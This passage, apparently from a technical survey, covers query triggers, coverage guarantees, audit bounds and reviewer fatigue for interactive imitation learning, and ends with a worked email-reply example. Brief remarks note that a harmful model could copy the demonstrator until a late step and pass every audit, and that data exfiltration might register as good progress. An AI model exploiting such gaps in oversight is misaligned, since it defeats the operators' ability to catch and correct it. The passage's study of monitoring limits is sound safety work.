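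The main test of ConformalDAgger is a simulation in which a robot arm carries a cup to a place that a simulated human prefers. The human also intervenes at random on 20% of steps. In one version, the human starts to prefer a different place in episode 5. With ConformalDAgger, interventions rose from about 20% of steps to about 60% in that episode. Interventions stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which uses disagreement among three networks and a classifier that predicts errors. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled at 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at 0.4. The retrained robot followed the human more closely with ConformalDAgger because it had collected more answers about the new behaviour.

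As described earlier, disagreement among models tends to miss this kind of change. ConformalDAgger detects it because the human's new answers contradict its predictions. The two methods performed about the same when the human did not change and when only the robot's starting position changed. The comparison of miss rates is less informative than the comparison of interventions, because Zhao and colleagues had to construct an interval for EnsembleDAgger, using three standard deviations of its networks' predictions.

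Zhao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. A human gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes and later switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger then requested up to about 35 steps of help, far more than before the switch, while requests from EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger rose only slightly. LazyDAgger requested help in a similar pattern, but not in every episode. After retraining, ConformalDAgger produced the clearest zigzag, though they judged this by eye.

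In both tests, the random 20% of answers served as a large query floor. Without it, the robot could get stuck with a narrow interval, because it would receive no answers and so could never widen the interval again.

### What the coverage guarantee means

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the miss rate can be from its target. For a constant step size s, a query probability p and actions that never differ by more than B, the gap after T steps is at most

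B/(sT) + 1/(pT).

With s = 0.006, p = 0.2, B = 0.02 and T = 100, the bound is about 0.08, so with a target of 10% the miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. If p is 0.01, the second term alone is 1, so the bound is useless.

The bound is stated for every run, but it holds only on average over the random draws that determine when the robot gets an answer. Suppose the human's action is outside the interval from the first step on. At p = 0.2, there is a 1.2% chance that the robot gets no answer in the first 20 steps. The interval then never widens during those steps, so the miss rate is 100%, although the bound allows at most 52%. The proof averages over the draws while treating the misses as fixed, but the draws affect the interval and therefore later misses. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) states the guarantee for updates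 of this type as an average. Its bound weakens as the smallest query probability in the run falls, so even a short period with very rare queries weakens it.

The update doesn't set the query cut-off either. In the simulation, the robot's query probability rose from 12% at a width of 0.04 to 50% at 0.06 and 88% at 0.08. Zhao and colleagues chose the midpoint of 0.06 by hand so that the robot would query occasionally but not excessively before the human's preference changed. At a midpoint of 0.03, queries took up 70% to 80% of the steps even in the first episode. At 0.18 or above, the robot could fail to react to the change. Between 0.03 and 0.15, the miss rate did not depend much on the midpoint.

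A more basic limitation is that the interval's width depends only on recent answers, not on the robot's situation. After a series of hits, the interval is as narrow for an unfamiliar object as for a familiar one. The method therefore adjusts the overall level of caution, but the designer needs another score to identify dangerous steps.

Coverage also doesn't measure divergence. A robot can have 99.9% coverage and infinite KL divergence if its rare mistakes include an action the human would never take. Conversely, if the human passes an obstacle on either side with equal probability, a robot that has learned those probabilities has no divergence, but half the human's answers differ from its plan. These misses widen the interval, so the robot starts to query about a choice it has already learned.

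### A target for the share of mistakes caught

The cut-off that ConformalDAgger leaves to the designer is what ASkDAgger adjusts. In this system, by Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, the robot shows the human its planned action with every query. The human either approves the plan or rejects it and demonstrates the right action, so every query reveals whether the robot would have made a mistake. The designer sets a target for one of three quantities:

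- *sensitivity*, the share of the robot's would-be mistakes that lead to a query
- *specificity*, the share of its correct plans that it carries out without a query
- the *success rate* of robot and human together.

The program recalculates the cut-off at every step. It uses recent scores and verdicts, going back far enough to include a minimum number of relevant verdicts, such as 15 rejected plans. Scores tend to fall as the robot learns, so the program first adjusts the older ones to the current level. It then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of a mistake at each score. For steps without a query, it draws the missing verdicts at random, using these probabilities, and then finds the cut-off that would have met the target on the real and drawn verdicts together. It repeats the draw and the cut-off calculation several times and uses the median cut-off.

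The program also has to account for the robot's random queries. If a fraction g of would-be mistakes exceeds the cut-off, and random queries catch a fraction r of the rest, the total sensitivity is g + r(1 − g). For a target sensitivity of 0.9 and a random query rate of 0.2, g must be (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875. Without this correction, the robot would query more than it needs to.

The random rate r also limits the possible targets. Sensitivity cannot be lower than r, and specificity cannot be higher than 1 − r. At r = 0.2, for example, random queries alone cover a fifth of the correct plans, wherever the cut-off is.

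Luijkx and colleagues tested the program on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with a classifier that learned from its queries and a random rate of 10%. They also removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. The table shows the sensitivity over all of training.

| Target | Full program | Without filled-in verdicts | Without adjusting older scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.304 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
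| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.236 | 0.448 |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.350 | 0.655 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.628 | 0.880 |

The third column shows how much error unrepresentative answers can cause. At a target of 0.9, a program that used only the verdicts it had received let through 37% of would-be mistakes instead of the intended 10%, despite the random queries. The full program was within 0.01 of all nine targets from 0.1 to 0.9.

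High sensitivity required many unnecessary queries. At a sensitivity target of 0.9, the classifier queried on about 45% of the digits it would have got right. This share rose only from 44% to 50% when the random query rate rose from 5% to 20%, so most of the unnecessary queries came from the score's poor ranking and not from random queries.

Filling in verdicts works well if the logistic curve has the right shape, but the curve can only rise or fall steadily with the score. It can't represent a robot that makes many mistakes at very low scores and at high ones but few at middling ones. In that case, it will mostly fit the high scores, because most of the answers are there. Weighting each answer by 1/p would correct this imbalance but increase the variance. Luijkx and colleagues don't do this, and digit classification may not be a hard test of the curve's shape.

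The program also worked on CLIPort, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves objects according to written instructions. With a target of 0.9 and a random rate of 0.2, sensitivity stayed near the target on all four tasks, and again when a real arm inserted bolts into a model engine. ASkDAgger needed far fewer new demonstrations than a version that used the same query rule but lacked its other components, so the reduction came from reusing the plans that the human approved or relabelled. In the bolt task, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds, compared with 7.0 seconds for demonstrating an action.

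A sensitivity target responds much better than a fixed query budget when mistakes become more common. In the earlier example of a change of machine, a quantile threshold left about 38 of 40 mistakes without a query, while a sensitivity of 0.9 would leave four. The number of uncaught mistakes still grows with the total, so a designer who wants to limit that number directly should set a target for the success rate. With that target, the program assumes that the human is always right.

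### Learning when the human would intervene

The remaining designs try to avoid adjusting a threshold for each task. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a score that predicts when the human would step in. The human watches the first two runs and corrects mistakes. The program then learns to score the human's actions −1, and to score the robot's planned actions +1 wherever they differ enough from the human's. It also passes part of each score back to the steps before it, so that the robot can query before a mistake instead of during one.

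In a driving simulator, Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. Cars trained with their method completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 84% for the expert. When the program did not pass scores back, the success rate fell to 57%. In a second task, navigating four rooms, their method succeeded 63% of the time after about 400 queries, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded 42% of the time after 2,000 queries. The experts in these tests were trained programs, and the figures come from the best checkpoint of each of five training runs.

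The method still has a threshold, the 95% quantile of the scores in situations the robot has already been in. The program keeps recalculating this quantile, so as the robot improves and the scores fall, the threshold falls too. Cai and colleagues argue that the falling scores make queries rarer, but the falling threshold offsets this. Any reduction in the expert's work has to come from shorter interventions, or from the robot getting into fewer difficult situations than before. In the driving task, the expert acted on 24% of all training steps, slightly more than the 21% with ThriftyDAgger.

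Missing answers also affect the score, because the program can label a planned action as a mistake only in situations where the human has acted. If the robot makes a confident mistake elsewhere, the mistake doesn't directly raise the score, and the method makes no random queries that would reveal it.

### Staying close to the expert's path

*TubeDAgger*, by Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), measures the robot's position relative to where the expert would normally be. Before training begins, a program records the expert's runs and constructs, for each moment, an ellipsoid that should contain the states the expert reaches. Together these ellipsoids form a tube through time. The expert takes over when the robot's distance from the centre exceeds a fraction of the radius, such as 0.8, and hands back control when the distance falls below a lower fraction, such as 0.5. These fractions have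 a similar meaning in every task because the tube is wider where the expert's runs vary more.

With TubeDAgger, control changed hands 84 times before a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah had learned its task, compared with 536 times with LazyDAgger and 109 with EnsembleDAgger. For a pole balanced on a cart, the counts were 32, 1,426 and 284, respectively. The paper also contains a second set of counts with different values, but TubeDAgger has the fewest changes, or ties for the fewest, in both sets.

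The results of Lemmel and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the method keeps the same reward and does not require tuning for each task. The half-cheetah's final reward was about 9,100 with TubeDAgger, 10,200 with LazyDAgger and 10,800 with EnsembleDAgger. In another set of runs, raising the two fractions from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.9 reduced the reward from about 7,300 to 5,200, and at 0.9 and 1 it was slightly negative. The method also requires matching the robot's current state to a moment in the expert's run. That is possible for a repeated movement but difficult for a task that a human may do at different speeds or in a different order.

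### Watching progress

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, ignore the robot's uncertainty altogether. They use Robometer-4B, a pretrained model that estimates from camera images and a written instruction how much of a task the robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot queries in either of two cases:

- Over the last 75 estimates, progress has fallen almost steadily (a rank correlation with time below −0.9) and is now at least 0.05 below its highest value in that period. This happens when the robot drops an object, for example.
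- Over the last 225 estimates, progress has shown no upward trend (a rank correlation below 0), as when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

Since the estimates describe the task and not the robot's policy, the settings can stay the same when the policy changes. In four simulated tasks, the best settings for each task distinguished failed runs from successful ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 96%. When Li and colleagues applied settings chosen on a single task to other tasks, balanced accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. With settings chosen on three tasks and applied to a fourth, there was no average loss in balanced accuracy, though the robot queried about 7% later than with settings chosen for that task.

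All the training experiments used the same settings, which were chosen on four simulated tasks. The table shows how often a real robot succeeded on its own before training and after two rounds of training, with 20 attempts each.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
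| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each attempt accounts for five percentage points, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance. The clearest result is that the settings worked without adjustment on new tasks, with a different kind of policy and a real robot.

However, the robot queries only after something has gone wrong. In the simulations, 225 estimates cover about 11 seconds, so a robot can keep missing a grasp for that long. At a balanced accuracy of 95%, the gate fired on failed runs after 30% to 45% of the time limit on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this delay makes the method less suitable for high-risk tasks and for failures that are hard to undo.

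### When the trigger no longer measures ignorance

TubeDAgger and Reward-DAgger measure unusual states and lack of progress instead of disagreement about the demonstrator, so they can trigger a query even when all the models make the same mistake. But a designer who replaces the disagreement mass θ with these measures loses the bounds on divergence.

The technician who inspects a machine on nine steps in a thousand shows the difference. An imitator that never inspects it keeps the machine running and stays within the usual range of states, so neither trigger fires. Both triggers would also miss it if the demonstrator changed their mind. For example, a robot that wipes a whiteboard with straight strokes makes progress even if the human now wants a zigzag. A program that sends a client's data to a stranger might finish its task sooner than the demonstrator would, which would look like excellent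 progress.

The imitator may also learn less from its queries. If a robot can predict exactly how the human would grasp a bottle but the bottle keeps slipping, its progress stalls and it queries, although the answer gives it little new information. If everything has gone well so far, it may not query at the next junction even when it cannot predict what the human would do there.

These triggers are therefore more useful alongside θ than in place of it. Suppose an imitator queries whenever θ exceeds a cut-off or progress stalls. The cut-off's bounds on bad events still hold if the stall trigger depends only on past events, because the extra queries hand more decisions to the demonstrator. The human's workload can rise to the sum of the two triggers' queries.

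An extra trigger can distort the imitator's behaviour if it depends on the action the imitator is about to take, as Cai and colleagues' trigger does. Suppose the demonstrator passes obstacles on the left half the time and the imitator correctly does the same, but the trigger causes a query whenever the imitator picks the right. The demonstrator answers "left" to half of these queries, so the imitator passes on the left with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Over ten obstacles, the probability of passing every one on the left rises about 58-fold, even though θ is zero throughout. The imitator can avoid this by deciding whether to query before it draws its action.

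## Checking a chosen setting before and during use

A chosen setting relies on assumptions about the candidate models, the uncertainty score and the demonstrator. The designer can test some of them on recorded decisions before the imitator acts alone, but can test others only while it is running.

### Sweeping the threshold

The easiest test is to replay a record in which the demonstrator made every decision. The program shows the imitator the demonstrator's answer only on steps where the imitator would have queried, and counts its mistakes on all the other steps. If the imitator saw every answer, it would learn from queries it never made and would look better than it is. Repeating the replay at many query thresholds gives a curve of mistakes against query load.

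A replay cannot show how one mistake leads to the next, so the few thresholds that do best in replay also need a live trial with the demonstrator watching.

When choosing between methods, the designer should compare whole curves. Li and colleagues consider it insufficient to compare methods at a single setting. They tried many settings for each gate and kept those that no other setting beat on both accuracy and speed of detection. Curves can cross. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) divided image classification between a program and a simulated expert. One older method beat its rivals when the program decided most cases, but did worse than them when the expert decided most. A designer whose demonstrator can answer 5% of steps needs the method that does best near 5%. The area under the whole curve, a common summary, also counts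 query rates that nobody would use.

*Return on human effort*, a measure used by Li and colleagues, can also mislead. It divides the success rate of robot and human together by one plus the share of episodes with an intervention. A robot that never asks and succeeds 65% of the time scores 0.65, while one that gets help in every episode and always succeeds scores 0.5. Choosing the threshold with the highest score would therefore be a mistake where failures are serious.

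The designer also has to choose the setting on one set of runs and test it on another. Suppose 100 settings all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the designer tries each one on 20 separate runs. Each setting has a 12% chance of no failures, so about 12 will look perfect, but the one the designer picks will still fail about twice in the next 20 runs. Li and colleagues chose from 3,600 configurations. They split their runs into five parts, chose a configuration on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for every part and for five random splits. They suspect that settings tuned on a single task transferred badly because chance results had influenced the selection.

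### Good results with the wrong probabilities

Suppose a sales representative offers a discount in 10% of replies, and the imitator does so in 30%. The representative might have sent any one of the imitator's replies, and the clients are happy. Counting successful conversations would not reveal a problem, even though the company gives away three times as many discounts.

Comparing single answers does not help either, since even an imitator with exactly the right probabilities would differ from the representative on 18% of these emails. The designer has to compare the imitator's probabilities with how often the representative gives each answer. Among 400 emails for which the imitator assigned a probability of 0.3 to a discount, the representative should have offered one in about 120. If they offered one in only 40, the probability is wrong.

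Errors can cancel out within such a group. If half the emails come from old clients, and the representative offers a discount to 60% of them and to none of the new clients, the total is again about 120. Checking old and new clients separately reveals the error, but nobody can check every possible distinction.

Another measure is the average logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the demonstrator's actual answers. In the discount example this is −0.441, and it would be −0.325 with the right probabilities. The difference, 0.116, is the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator. The designer does not know the best possible score, so they can use this measure only to compare imitators. The theoretical bounds use the opposite divergence, from the imitator to the demonstrator. Unlike that divergence, this measure barely penalizes actions that the demonstrator would never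 take.

Free text has too many possible actions for these checks. A designer can instead show a judge, either a person or a trained classifier, replies to similar emails, half from the representative and half from the imitator. If the judge names the right source with accuracy a, the average total variation is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 60% over many replies suggests an average total variation of at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50% is little evidence that the two sources match, because a better judge might spot a difference.

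### What a clean audit proves

During use, operators can audit randomly chosen steps on which the imitator would have acted alone. A random query floor provides these audits automatically. The demonstrator should first answer without seeing the imitator's plan, then judge whether the plan would have been a serious error.

If n audits find no serious error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

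1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has come to harm, and warn against concluding that the treatment is harmless. With 300 clean audits the bound is about 1%, which still allows 100 errors in 10,000 steps. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 audits, more than a run of 10,000 steps contains.

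A single error among 300 audits raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%. Once errors occur, a precise bound requires many samples. If the true rate is 1%, it takes about 29,800 samples to expect an upper bound of 1.1%, according to *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare.

The bound covers only the period and the kinds of situation that the audits sampled. A harmful model that copies the demonstrator until step 10,000, as in the earlier example, would pass every audit before that step.

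### Looking more than once

This bound holds only if the operators fix the number of audits in advance. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 1%, and they audit in batches of 300, discarding any batch with an error and starting again. Each batch has a 4.9% chance of having no errors, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of 20 batches will have none. The operators would then falsely claim that the error rate is below 1%.

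Statisticians have developed methods that remain valid however often you check the data. One is the *confidence sequence*, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has its stated probability of containing the true value at only one sample size.

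Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, use a test based on imaginary bets. To test whether the error rate is below r, the operators start with a capital of 1 and multiply it after every audit by

1 + λ·(r − error),

where "error" is 1 for a serious error and 0 otherwise. The stake λ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − r), and operators must set it before they see the result. If the true rate is r or higher, the capital does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The operators can look after every audit and conclude that the rate is below r as soon as the capital reaches 20.

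For r = 1% and the highest stake, this takes 299 clean audits, the same number the ordinary bound requires, but a single error reduces the capital to zero and ends the test. At half that stake, the test takes 595 clean audits. An error then only halves the capital, and another 138 clean audits restore it.

Xu and colleagues assume a constant error rate, but an imitator's error rate can change as it keeps learning. Their argument extends to a changing rate if the stake stays the same throughout, although they do not state this themselves. The conclusion then applies to the average rate over the audited steps, which can be low even if the rate has recently risen.

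The same test can also set the cut-off. The operators begin by querying the human at every step, run a separate test for each possible cut-off, and raise the cut-off only as far as the tests have passed. The guarantee assumes that the cut-off does not affect which situations arise, which is rarely true of an imitator.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that can be used to compare an imitator with its replacement. The test needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier ones, but it records only success or failure, so it would miss the extra discounts.

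### How many queries a person can answer well

Queries and audits depend on the quality of the answers, and there is growing evidence that people answer less carefully when they are asked often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so people with more at stake may do better. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing such prompts with an automatic check.

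Attention may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals.

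The content of queries matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts. The paper recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

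A lower cut-off can make a system less safe by tiring the reviewer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 checks and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further check, down to a minimum of 20%. When the program sent all 125 actions to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers of agents' actions.

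Fatigue also undermines the theory. To prove their bounds on KL divergence and bad events, Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's behaviour does not depend on which earlier steps were queries. A person who becomes careless after many queries violates this assumption, and the imitator then learns from the careless answers.

Switching control rapidly between the human and the program can also make the human's answers worse. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares two methods of sharing control of a car. One decides by a coin toss at every time step whether the car follows the human or the program, and the other leaves the human in control for as long as they want. Driving became unstable in the later rounds of the coin-toss method. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the steering felt delayed, which made the drivers' corrections worse.

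A designer can measure a reviewer's attention by occasionally planting a proposed action that is clearly wrong, as Anthropic did, and keeping the reviewer's answers to these out of the imitator's data. Even a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted mistakes may miss up to 14% of such mistakes in the long run. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, though they have not tested either.

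### Symptoms and remedies

A query rate normally falls as answers accumulate, but the pace varies between people. In *I3L* (2026), three people corrected a robot that was learning to hang up mugs. Their shares of interventions fell from 16.1% after the first round to 11.8% over all three rounds, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. Cumulative figures lag behind the current rate because they include earlier rounds. If the rounds were equally long, the second person's share in the last two rounds averaged about 13%. Operators should therefore plot the rate over recent steps, separately for each demonstrator.

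| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Queries never fall | The score reacts to the demonstrator's random choices; wrong models are hard to tell apart; the demonstrator keeps changing | Use disagreement between models as the score; add a warm start; budget for a constant query rate |
| Queries stop early | Lock-in below the cut-off; α is too large; no candidate is right | Add a random query floor; lower α or the cut-off; widen the model class |
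| Audits find confident errors | The models share a mistake; the score ranks situations wrongly | Add models with other inputs or designs; require approval for dangerous kinds of situation |
| Queries surge after a model update | The scale of the score has changed; the new models disagree more | Replay recorded answers; set the cut-off again on separate runs; restart the audit count |
| The human approves without looking | Too many queries; prompts that hide the consequences | Ask for an answer before showing the plan; plant mistakes; reduce the load |

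A surge in queries after an update may also be justified, if the new models disagree where the old ones shared a mistake. Operators should look at a sample of the new queries before they raise the cut-off. Recalibration needs plenty of data. Li and colleagues left three gates out of their tests on a real robot because 20 new runs after each update gave highly unstable thresholds. The audit count has to restart after each update because clean audits of the old version are no evidence about the new one.

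### An imitator that answers routine email

Suppose a company wants an imitator to answer 100 routine emails per working day, or 25,000 a year, by choosing among ten standard replies. The sales representative who normally answers them has time to answer 2,500 a year. The worst mistake is confirming a cancellation the client did not ask for. The company estimates that the representative has a 0.1% chance of doing this within a year, and it accepts at most a 1% chance with the imitator.

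If one of the 1,000 equally weighted candidate models is exactly right, its prior weight w is 0.001. The designer allows a risk of δ = 0.5% of losing the true model, which gives α = δw = 5 × 10⁻⁶. The other 0.5% of the allowed risk is for drift while the true model stays in the top set.

The imitator asks a human whenever θ exceeds a cut-off c. As derived earlier, the chance of a wrong cancellation is then at most 0.1%/(1 − c)^25,000, plus δ. The designer replays last year's emails at four cut-offs, then tests the chosen one on emails from the year before that. The query counts here are invented.

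| Cut-off | Queries after a warm start | Bound on the chance of a wrong cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 350 | none |
| 0.0001 | 480 | 1.7% |
| 0.00004 | 600 | 0.77% |
| 0.00001 | 1,100 | 0.63% |

The third cut-off, one divided by the number of emails, meets the requirement. The fourth would take 500 more queries to lower the bound by 0.14 percentage points.

The representative answers the first 500 emails. After that, α and the cut-off stay fixed because the length of the run is known. For a two-year run, the designer would set the cut-off at 0.00002 from the start.

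Below the cut-off, the imitator queries on a random 2% of emails. This floor produces about 470 queries in the year, which serve as the audits. The representative also answers every email that mentions ending a contract or a legal dispute, about 250 in all. This rule depends only on the incoming email, so it does not distort the imitator's choice of reply.

The total is about 1,820 answers, which leaves 680 of the budget in reserve. After the warm start, the representative answers between five and six emails a day, far fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers missed almost everything. If the budget runs out, the remaining queries wait. The program sends all replies at the same two times each day so clients do not react differently to the ones the representative chose.

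If the operators test for an error rate below 2% at half the highest stake, they need 296 clean audits, or about seven months.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the true model | at most 0.5% | guaranteed if w is at least 0.001 |
| Chance of a wrong cancellation in the year | at most 0.77% | guaranteed if, in addition, the representative's own chance is at most 0.1% and neither they nor the clients behave differently because of the queries |
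| Queries caused by disagreement | about 600 | measured in the replay |
| Random audits | about 470 | expected number, set by the floor |
| Serious errors when acting alone | below 0.63% of emails | measured with 95% confidence, if all 470 audits are clean |
| Care taken over answers | share of planted mistakes caught | measured |

The theory gives no useful limit on queries here, because S is about 1.9 × 10²¹. The company also cannot confirm its figure of 0.1% from experience, since ten years without a wrong cancellation would only bound the yearly chance of one at 26%. If it replaces the list of candidates with a few trained networks, the first two rows are no longer guaranteed. Audits cannot replace those guarantees, because even a rate of 0.63% would allow about 150 serious errors a year, and a bound of one in 10,000 would require more audits than there are emails.
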